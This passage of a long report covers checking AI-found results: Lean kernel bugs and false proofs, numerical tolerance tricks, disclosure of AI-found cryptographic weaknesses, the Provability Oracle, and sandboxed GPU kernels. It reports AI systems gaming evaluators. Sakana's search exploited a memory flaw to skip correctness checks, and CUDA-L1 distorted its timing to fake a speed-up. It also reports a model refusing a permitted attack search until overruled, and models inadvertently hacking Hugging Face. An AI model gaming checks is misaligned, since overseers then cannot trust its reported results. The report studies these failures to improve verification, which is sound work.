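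| Memory fault on machines with at least 18 GB free (August 21) | Official kernel | Nanoda |
| Errors in old versions of GMP (August 21) | Official kernel | Kernels that do not use GMP |

No single alternative kernel would have caught everything. The best protection is to check a proof with several independently written kernels, since a false proof would have to pass all of them.

Lean now makes it easy to check a proof with more than one kernel. Since version 4.35, it has come with four kernels besides the official one, and two of the four have proofs of their own correctness. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the first, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also proved that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets in which all the accepted statements are true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche's algorithm can't accept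 a proof of one if set theory is consistent.

The official kernel checked this proof, so confidence in con-leche depends partly on that kernel. The proof also does not cover the compiler and other software that con-leche needs to run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura argues that the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers, so a user should run both con-leche and con-ron.

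In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians rushed to check it with con-leche. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) also addresses the worry that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had seen publicity stunts that made it look as if agents did this, but he had not yet seen an agent try it without being explicitly asked to.

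The bugs found that summer show that models can break a kernel, but Breitner's experience suggests that they don't usually try. That is some comfort to a mathematician who asks for one proof, but less to someone running a search with thousands of candidates, any of which could hit a bug by accident.

### Axioms and the Fermat "proof"

Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements it assumes. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, they allow a proof to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and to treat equivalent objects as the same object. An author can add more axioms, including false ones, and can mark an unfinished part of a proof with the word "sorry", which Lean treats as an axiom. The blue ticks can appear beside a theorem even if an earlier result it depends on is unfinished. The Lean command `#print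 axioms` lists every axiom a theorem's proof depends on.

That list exposed another false proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's Lean proof of it runs to 13 million lines. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of a few lines, with blue ticks. According to its *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the company had found a bug in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of code review.

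This time the fault was outside the kernel. To save time, a Lean proof can have compiled code do a calculation and then assume the answer as an axiom, a shortcut called native evaluation. For one text operation, the compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's own definition. A proof used both answers to derive a contradiction, and then Fermat's theorem, since any statement follows from a contradiction.

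For this theorem, the command printed the three standard axioms and then a fourth, whose name showed that it came from native evaluation. A second kernel would have helped less here, because any kernel that allowed the fourth axiom would also have accepted the proof. By contrast, the Collatz disproof had nothing suspicious in its list of axioms, and only a different kernel could catch its flaw, so a user needs to both check the axioms and run a second kernel.

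About three hours after the bug was reported, Lean's developers merged a fix for the part that affected memory safety, and they removed the remaining mismatch within five days. Native evaluation is still available, and according to the manual it is generally trustworthy inside well-tested commands. However, its users have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

### Whether the statement matches the question

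A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one they wanted. If someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and forgets to require that the numbers be positive, the formal statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A search that may either prove or disprove the statement would find this counterexample at once, and every kernel would correctly accept the disproof, even though it doesn't refute the intended theorem.

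A formula copied from a textbook can change meaning in Lean without causing an error. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers can't go below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing a fraction by zero gives zero. A statement can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions.

Deliberate tricks are possible too. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidance for people who announce Lean proofs, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". An author can also redefine the whole numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's theorem. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files, five of which seemed to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of those five used altered definitions or types and passed every automated check, including a second kernel, so only someone who read the definitions could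 catch them.

The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line to state. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. For a result that isn't in Mathlib, the guidelines call for a Lean expert to confirm the translation.

Comparator can then check that the searcher has proved the agreed statement. The user writes a file that contains the theorem with its proof left blank, and the searcher returns a file with the proof filled in. Comparator checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use, so the searcher cannot change what the theorem means. It also rejects any axiom the user has not permitted. It would still miss an error in the user's own file.

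### Constructions found by numerical search

AlphaEvolve mostly produces mathematical objects, with a program to check them and no formal proof. A valid object can settle a question in one direction. A valid arrangement of 593 spheres proves that at least 593 fit, but a failed search for 594 doesn't prove that 594 can't fit. Ordinary computer arithmetic can leave an object's validity in doubt.

Computers usually store fractions to about 16 significant digits, so 0.1 + 0.2 does not come out as exactly 0.3, and an evaluator that required exact equality would reject good candidates. Many evaluators therefore allow a small tolerance, which a search can use to raise its score. Suppose the task is to place 26 circles in a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and the evaluator allows overlaps of up to one millionth. The search can then make every radius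 half a millionth too large, which adds 13 millionths to the score. That could make a result appear to beat a record when the true sums differ only in the sixth decimal place. The user can remove this gain by shrinking every radius by the full tolerance and checking the result with exact fractions.

Conditions that must hold at infinitely many points are harder to check, as Georgiev and colleagues found with their leaky verifiers. An evaluator that checks only certain points to see whether a function is positive can rule out negative values between them if there is a known limit on the function's slope. If the test points are 0.001 apart and the slope never exceeds 10 in either direction, every other point lies within 0.0005 of a test point, so the function can be at most 0.005 lower there than at the nearest test point. Values above 0.005 at all the test points then prove that the function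 is positive everywhere in the range.

Sometimes a finite check fully verifies a result if the object is chosen well. One problem that Georgiev and colleagues studied is to choose a distribution between −1/4 and 1/4 so that the sum of two independent draws from it has a density with the lowest possible peak. Mathematicians had already shown that this lowest peak lies between 1.28 and 1.50992, so any distribution with a peak below 1.50992 improves the upper bound. If the distribution is a bar chart with bars of equal width, the density of the sum consists of straight lines joining finitely many points. Its peak must be at one of those points, so a program can calculate it exactly.

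Georgiev and colleagues also found that searches sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions, which the evaluator had to exclude. As with a badly written theorem, the numerical object passes every condition in the evaluator, but the user left out one they cared about.

A construction meant to work for infinitely many cases needs a proof, however many cases it passes. The team looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a space where arithmetic wraps around at a prime p. AlphaEvolve wrote programs meant to work for many values of p, and the evaluator averaged their scores over many large primes. In three dimensions, Deep Think, a Google AI system for mathematical reasoning, found a formula for the size of one construction, along with a proof. The team compared the formula with the construction's size for several primes, then used AlphaProof to translate the proof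 into Lean. The result covers only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. AI systems have written much longer Lean proofs since then (2025). Still, constructions from a single project were checked to very different degrees, and readers could not tell from the scores how well each one had been checked.

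### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, reports that around 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned in its notes that results without formal proofs might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

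The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a wrong sign. The mistake broke one paper's argument, along with a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code.

A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a kernel would have rejected the step. A formal proof of either dependent result would also have failed at the faulty construction, unless the author had assumed it as an axiom, which would then have appeared in the axiom list.

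The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because all three came from one mistake. A single mistake placed at random would have been in a paper without code about 55% of the time. The way a kernel works is a better reason to trust formal proofs.

Xena also warns against taking the presence of Lean code as proof that a result is correct. Readers need to test AI-generated code first, and in November nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release. The code might, for example, cover a supporting result but not the main theorem. The release therefore contained three kinds of paper: those with a properly tested proof of the main theorem, those with code that still needed testing, and those that an expert had to read line by line.

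### A checklist

Someone who receives a search-found result can check it in this order:

1. **Read the statement.** Find the formal version of the main theorem and read every definition it uses that isn't from a trusted library. Compare it with Mathlib's version if there is one. Ask whether the conditions can ever be met, and try a few small or extreme cases, such as zero. If there is no formal proof, have an expert read the argument. For a numerical construction, repeat the check with exact arithmetic or proven error bounds.
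2. **List the axioms.** Run `#print axioms` on the main theorem. The names `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are standard. `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing, and a name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on compiled code. Any other name is an assumption that the author added and must justify.
3. **Run a second kernel.** Put the agreed statement in a separate file and run `lake comparator` with the `--paranoid` option, which uses several kernels. Install current versions first and write down which ones you used. If the developers later fix a flaw in a kernel, run the proof through the repaired version.

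## What a correct mathematical result lets people do

A theorem can pass every check on that list and still do harm, because the checks establish only that it is true and is the theorem people wanted, not what it lets people do. Readers may learn a method they can use, roughly what resources the method needs, or only that somebody has found a method.

These effects are clearest in cryptography, where security depends on certain calculations being impractical to carry out. A result that makes one of them practical advances mathematics but harms everyone who relied on its difficulty. Attacks also suit automated search, because a recovered key either works or doesn't, so the evaluator can be almost error-free. An attacker with a working method also doesn't need a proof. The score doesn't measure how many people's messages the method would expose.

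### Attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened cipher

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. They released both on July 28.

The first is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a browser confirm that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contest to find signature schemes that would withstand attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

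HAWK's security depends on a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether finding one efficiently was possible. Mythos found one in about 60 hours of work.

Cryptographers measure the work an attack takes in bits, where n bits means about 2ⁿ steps. The new attack roughly halves HAWK's security bits, which reduces the number of steps to about its square root. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a challenge, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. The designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so the attack has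 probably ended its chances of becoming a standard. Mythos applied known tools more thoroughly than the specialists had and needed no fundamentally new mathematics, so other schemes that few people have studied may be vulnerable to the same approach.

The second attack, on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), matters much less. AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers gauge its strength by attacking versions with fewer. The new attack breaks seven rounds, as earlier attacks did, and is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best of them. But the attacker must first choose 2¹⁰⁵ messages and get the key's owner to encrypt them, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The result is a modest step beyond work from 2013, and the gain in speed is only theoretical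 because nobody can run the attack.

The HAWK attack was also easier to verify than the AES attack, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Mythos devised the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Neither attack put anyone's data at risk, because no product used HAWK or seven-round AES. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to US government and industry partners, and then published in full. For that use, the evaluator measured nearly all of each attack's effect. The main effect it did not measure was the news that about $100,000 of computing could expose a flaw that experts had missed for two years. The same money could pay for a search against a system in use, and Anthropic's researchers ended by asking what to do if such a search succeeded.

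### What a factored number shows about cost

RSA, one of the main methods for securing web connections, is safe only while nobody can factor a very large number into its two primes. Researchers measure progress on a set of challenge numbers. They factored an 829-bit number in 2020, and the set also includes numbers of 862 and 896 bits. Suppose an AI agent factors the 896-bit number by adapting existing open-source software to graphics processors and running it on idle machines.

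Nobody protects anything with the challenge numbers, so their factors would be harmless, but the work needed to find them would indicate how much work it takes to break a real key. By the standard formula for the best public factoring method, with its smaller terms left out, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Anyone with machines that could factor an 896-bit number in a week could therefore break a 1024-bit key by running them for about seven months. By the same formula, a 2048-bit key, the usual size today, would take about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one.

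So an evaluator can fully check the arithmetic of a factorization without measuring the effect of demonstrating that it can be done. In this example, the demonstration would probably help defenders more than attackers. Both would learn how hard an old key is to break, but defenders can already respond by using longer keys.

### The December 2026 weaknesses

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the US government's code-breaking agency, announced with two other federal cybersecurity offices that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so rewriting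 the software that uses it would not remove them.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the government before they told the public. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Newsletter writer BagheeraAltered's *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (2026) lists other details they left out, including which algorithms are affected, whether an attack needs a quantum computer and what it would cost. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

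Many people confused these findings with four papers on lattices that Anthropic had published on November 30. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), by the anoni.net community, says that after CNBC reported the papers and the NSA's warning together, rumours spread that no encryption was safe. The companies say the two are unrelated. As of December 5, there was no public record of anyone breaking an encryption system in use.

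The government's remedy is a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematical principles and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, moved its target from 2029 to 2027. A June executive order gives US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to finish the move (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). For systems that can't change yet, the NSA suggests stopgaps such as 3,072-bit RSA.

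If an encryption method fails, switching to a new one won't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read once they can. The risk is smaller for signatures, because a forged signature is useful only while somebody's software still accepts the old method. Retiring that method in time prevents most of the harm.

Migrating too quickly also has risks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) fears that a rushed migration will cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. The November papers partly support that caution. NIST's main post-quantum standards use lattices, and Anthropic said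 its results lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with extra structure, although they had no practical consequences for today's systems.

### What an announcement gives away

The companies and the government tried to reveal little more than that weaknesses exist, but outsiders soon worked out more. The NSA's guidance lists encryption methods for operators to find and remove. It doesn't say that anyone has broken them, and none is approved for national security systems. Even so, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the undisclosed discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Elliptic curves are the main alternative to RSA. Soghoian adds that Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense, which can fall well short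 of a practical attack. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects posts by Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

This shows why partial disclosure is hard to contain, though it doesn't establish what the companies found. Defenders need to know what to replace, and attackers can read the same instructions.

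Announcing that a weakness has been found can make it worthwhile for others to search, even if the announcement doesn't identify the weakness. Suppose a rival team believes that a search costing $100,000 has a one in a thousand chance of finding a weakness worth $50 million to it. The expected return is $50,000, so the search isn't worth the money. If a credible announcement raises the team's estimate to one in ten, the expected return becomes $5 million.

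The AES work shows, on a small scale, how much it matters to believe that a result is possible. Mythos at first refused to look for a better attack because it considered one impossible. The researchers gave it no mathematical hints, but they told it to search for new ideas and rejected its proposals to switch to an easier cipher. It found the attack within days. A team that knows someone else has succeeded has a much better reason to persist.

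How much an announcement reveals also depends on how unexpected it is. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, says such a warning from the NSA is "quite rare", which makes it a strong signal. But rumours were already circulating. Zvi (2026) recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted that algorithms found by AI would break some cryptography in use.

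An announcement does more good than harm if it saves defenders more time than it saves attackers. The weak system is exposed from the day attackers have a working method until defenders finish replacing it. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Policy | Attackers have a method | Defenders finish | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Month 24 | Month 60 | 36 months |
| Announce the weakness, withhold the method | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
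| Publish everything | Month 0 | Month 15 | 15 months |

Here the announcement is by far the best choice, even though it halves the time attackers need. But if defenders ignored it and still took until month 60, they would be exposed for 48 months, which is worse than if nothing had been announced. A warning therefore has to persuade people to act, and a vague one may not.

Defenders move at very different speeds. Estimates in this debate of China's lag behind American AI run from 90 days to about a year. If a rival needs that long to find the weaknesses, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare might finish in time, but agencies that wait for their 2030 deadline would not. NIST says it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

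### Whether to keep looking

The dispute is about the research itself as well as its publication. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Reuters, in Geo News, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. They also said the agency was considering whether to require security clearances and the right to see significant findings first. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says that it came from the Trump administration and that it was unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

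Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts caution over disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people can trust a system only if it has withstood determined attempts to break it. She also argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, because nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their joint statement. All three have an interest in the outcome, since Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and the two AI companies would have to obey any restrictions.

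The argument is strongest for systems that nobody has deployed yet. Finding the flaw in HAWK before adoption meant that its designers lost a candidate, but it didn't harm the public. The argument is also strong where several groups are close to the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. But a pause may still delay adversaries who will eventually succeed. A year's delay is valuable if defenders need another year, so the argument doesn't by itself rule out a pause.

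In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that a pause at the three leading companies would gain between a few months and a year or two. He rejects the claim that governments can't restrict mathematics, and supports letting the US government decide. But he also thinks defenders wouldn't know what was going to break, or when, and would find it harder to persuade others to prepare. Nic Carter, whom he quotes, expects users of Chinese models with freely available weights to make the discoveries six to nine months later, and doubts that they would disclose them responsibly.

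A pause in attack research also slows defensive work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that designers of a new algorithm have to look for attacks on it, and those attacks may also work on older algorithms. Altman still thinks the government is right to decide who may see what. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry figures and independent experts disagree, saying controls on research would harm national security.

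Soghoian objects to leaving the decision to the NSA for a different reason. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has a reason to keep a weakness secret and exploit it. The US government has a formal process for deciding when to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it is biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

### Results with little direct use

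Most theorems raise none of these problems. The newly proved Riemann hypothesis doesn't either, even though it concerns prime numbers and RSA keys are made of primes. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the standard estimate.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be of little help to someone trying to break RSA encryption. A program that makes RSA keys picks large odd numbers at random until it finds a prime. Near 2¹⁰²⁴, about one odd number in 355 is prime, which follows from the prime number theorem, proved in 1896. The hypothesis implies a much smaller bound on the error in such estimates, but knowing how many primes there are doesn't reveal which two were used to make a particular key.

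More generally, proving a widely believed statement mainly adds certainty, because people could already act as if it were true. People had long believed the hypothesis, and a program that relied on it ran just as fast when it was a conjecture. A new attack, by contrast, lets people do something nobody could do before, even if nobody can prove that it always works.

The same is true of the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's researchers resolved with GPT in 2026. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in a plane, and no security system depends on the answer.

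A proof's techniques may still be useful elsewhere, and the proof is also evidence of what its author can do. The US agencies treated mathematical results as this kind of evidence in their December statement, when they warned that AI models' success on unsolved mathematical problems has real implications for digital security. So a proof of a theorem with no direct use can be a reason to check cryptography that rests on other theorems.

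### The Provability Oracle

One way to keep readers from misusing a method is never to let them see it. *Relevant limited AI*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and alexei, describes an extreme version of this, the Provability Oracle, which works much like the "true", "false" or "gave up" system described earlier under slack. A simple verifier in a sandbox checks the AI's proof of a given theorem, reports 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then discards the proof. The AI doesn't know the verifier's exact code.

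This design blocks most of the ways an artifact can have effects. Nobody runs the proof, copies it or learns a technique from it, and the AI has almost no slack. These protections depend on the verifier having no exploitable flaw, which is hard to guarantee, as the proof kernels discussed earlier show.

Yudkowsky and alexei object that such a system achieves too little. They want an AI that is limited enough to be safe but useful enough to prevent a catastrophe from other AI systems. They write that nobody has proposed a plan that could save the world using only the knowledge of which theorems are provable. They add that humanity could not agree to build only Provability Oracles forever, and that the Oracle has no obvious use that would stop people from building more dangerous systems. A tool that fails this very demanding test could still be worth a great deal to mathematicians or to engineers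 who want to know whether a design meets its specification.

The Oracle's one-bit answer could also be very useful to an attacker, because whoever asks the question chooses what the bit is about. Suppose someone wants the smaller prime factor of 91, which must be at most 9. They ask the Oracle to prove that 91 has a factor from 2 to 5, and it reports 0. They ask the same about 6 to 7, and it reports 1. They then ask about 6 alone, and it reports 0, so the answer is 7. Since a 0 may only mean that the AI found no proof, a careful user would also submit the opposite statement each time.

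Each question halves the range. The smaller factor of a 2048-bit RSA key has at most 1,024 bits, so a user could recover the key with about 1,000 questions, or twice that if they also ask the opposite of each one. They could do this even though the Oracle discards every proof. It works only if the AI can find the proofs, which for such a key probably means it can factor the number.

Even a single yes-or-no answer can matter. Someone could ask whether any program shorter than a million characters recovers at least half of all keys of a certain type in fewer than 2⁶⁰ steps. The length limit rules out programs that simply contain a table of every key. If the answer were 1, for yes, attackers would learn that the search for such a program is worth running, and defenders would learn that they should start moving away from that type of key. The public was in a similar position in December 2026,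 when it learned that a weakness existed but not how to use it. The Oracle is therefore closed only for questions whose answers are safe to know, and someone has to judge whether they are safe before asking.

### Questions to ask before publishing

1. Does any system in use depend on this result being false, or on a calculation remaining expensive? For HAWK the answer was no, and full publication was easy to justify. If the answer is yes, the remaining questions apply.
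2. What would readers learn beyond the statement? The method, the cost and the existence of an attack are separate pieces of information, and the discoverer can sometimes release one without the others. Breaking a challenge key, for example, can show that an attack works without revealing how.
3. How long would others take to find it, and how much sooner would they succeed if they knew it existed? Independent discovery by two groups suggests that secrecy won't last long.
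4. Can defenders replace what the result breaks, and how soon? The owner of a 1024-bit RSA key can switch to a longer one. A new standard takes years to install, and with a hazardous biological design there may be nothing to replace.
5. Which losses would be permanent? Recorded messages stay exposed after an upgrade, and nobody can withdraw a published method.
6. Who should hear first, and who else should have a say? The people who maintain the affected system need time to act. An agency that could exploit the weakness should not be the only one to decide how long it stays secret.

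## Code components tested in a sandbox

A theorem has effects mainly through what people learn from it. Code also has effects every time it runs, and these depend on where it runs. A search system normally tests each candidate program in a sandbox, which limits the files, memory and network connections it can use. A good score reflects only how the program behaved in the sandbox on the evaluator's test inputs.

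### Three uses of the same code

Suppose a search returns a program that packs circles into a square. A mathematician might run it once in the sandbox, copy the circles' positions and delete the program. Bugs in the program then hardly matter, because the mathematician can check the positions directly. The main danger is that the program does something else while it runs. The sandbox should prevent this, but its isolation also needs checking, since in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the company Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*.

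A manufacturer might instead build the program into software that decides how to cut discs from sheet metal. The program would then take its inputs from other code, share memory with it and have the same permissions. If the sandbox had no network connection, any attempt to send data out would have failed during the tests, perhaps without changing the score. The same attempt could succeed in the manufacturer's software unless the manufacturer blocks it there too.

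Years later, an engineer might copy the program into a product that handles much larger sheets or runs on a different processor. Nobody has tested it there, and the engineer may not know the assumptions behind the original tests. A program that is closed when someone runs it for its output can therefore become open when someone installs or copies it.

### What the evaluator of a GPU kernel measures

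Some of the best evidence on such tests comes from searches for faster GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that a graphics chip runs in many parallel copies, and is unrelated to the proof-checking kernels discussed earlier. These programs take up most of the computing time of AI models, so a faster one can save a lot of money.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluator for 235 kernel-writing problems from the chipmaker Nvidia. The evaluator runs a slow but readable reference program and the candidate on the same random inputs and compares their outputs. Most problems come with about 16 input sizes. To measure speed, it runs the candidate ten times as a warm-up, times 50 more runs, and repeats this three times. It clears the chip's cache before every timed run so that data left from the previous run can't speed up the next one.

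The comparison has to allow some tolerance, because rounded sums depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't hold the exact answer. Adding 1 twice therefore still gives 16,777,216, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Fast kernels often add numbers in a different order from the reference, so two correct kernels can disagree slightly.

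Even a careful evaluator of this kind tests only a small sample of the possible inputs. If a bug affects one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time.

Running time can also reveal secrets. Suppose a search looks for the fastest way to compare a typed password with the correct one. Code that stops at the first wrong character gives the same answers as code that checks every character, but it scores higher because it is faster. An attacker who can measure its running time precisely can work out the password one character at a time. For eight characters, each a letter or digit, that takes at most 496 guesses instead of up to 218 trillion. Stronger selection for speed therefore makes a leak more likely.

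A typical score also doesn't measure how much memory the code needs, what its permissions would let it do, or whether an engineer could understand it well enough to repair it. Other faults appear only when the code runs alongside other code. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes AI-written kernels that passed their tests but had such faults. Some stored a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and would have kept using it after the weights changed. Others worked correctly only if their data was in one continuous block of memory. A third group put work in a different queue from the rest of the program, so one part could read a result before another had finished writing it.

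### AlphaEvolve's kernels

AlphaEvolve's two best-known kernel speed-ups needed different checks because the search could change different things in each. In the kernel for training Gemini, AlphaEvolve could change only how a large matrix multiplication is split into tiles. A chip can't hold large matrices in its fastest memory, so the kernel works on one tile at a time. If each tile of the result is T numbers wide and T high, the chip uses every number it loads T times, so doubling T halves the loading, as long as the tile still fits in fast memory. The best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip, and AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose it.

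A bad choice would slow the kernel but would not change its answer, apart from small differences in rounding. Novikov and colleagues call this correctness by construction. They collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, gave half to the search and kept the other half to test the winner. The winner ran the kernel 23% faster than the experts' rule, which saves about 19% of the kernel's time. That is consistent with the 1% cut in Gemini's training time if the kernel had taken up about 5% of that time.

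An accurate score for a component can therefore still be a poor guide to the component's effect on the whole program. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, where they optimized kernels that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Speeding up single operations did not make the whole calculation faster, so they scored candidates on the time the full calculation took. Within 24 hours, the search had cut the time for one central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4.

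AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, and any edit could have changed the answer. The team compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. In the one model configuration that the team optimised, the kernel ran 32% faster and the code around it ran 15% faster.

Limiting what a search can edit is usually the safeguard that takes less work, because experts have to check the limits only once instead of reviewing new code each time. But the limits also rule out any improvement that lies outside them.

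Gorantala and colleagues' first evaluator didn't cover every value in a small lookup table, so they had to extend it to test them all. They also warned that AI-written cryptographic code might leak secrets through side channels, such as its running time. The security checks they describe cover the strength of the encryption and failed decryptions, but not timing. That gap matters less here because a server running these kernels handles only encrypted data, but the same checks would be inadequate for code that handles a secret key.

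### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses evolutionary search to find kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Sakana claimed that these kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as the same operations in PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models.

Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. According to Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and concluded that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the exploit let a kernel avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana admitted this and added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

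Those tasks came from KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing problems. Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported on a new version of Sakana's system in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times once the team excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. The outputs of some tasks barely changed from one random input to the next, and KernelBench tested every task with a single configuration of inputs. Some cheating kernels appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. Because these figures come from a new run, they do not show how much the exploit inflated the February results.

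Sakana had also published an archive of about 30,000 kernels from the original system. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* used a language model to review archived kernels for 57 problems. For each problem, the model started with the fastest kernel marked correct and moved on to slower ones until it accepted one. It reviewed 450 kernels and accepted 52, of which 24 had minor faults. By Sakana's timings, the accepted kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch. This average covers different problems from the 1.49, so the two are not directly comparable, but both are far below the original claim.

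*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes another system that, like Sakana's, misled its evaluator. A model trained by reinforcement learning created extra queues of work on the chip, which distorted the timing. The evaluator recorded an 18-fold speed-up, although the calculation ran no faster than before.

### How well reviewers catch exploits

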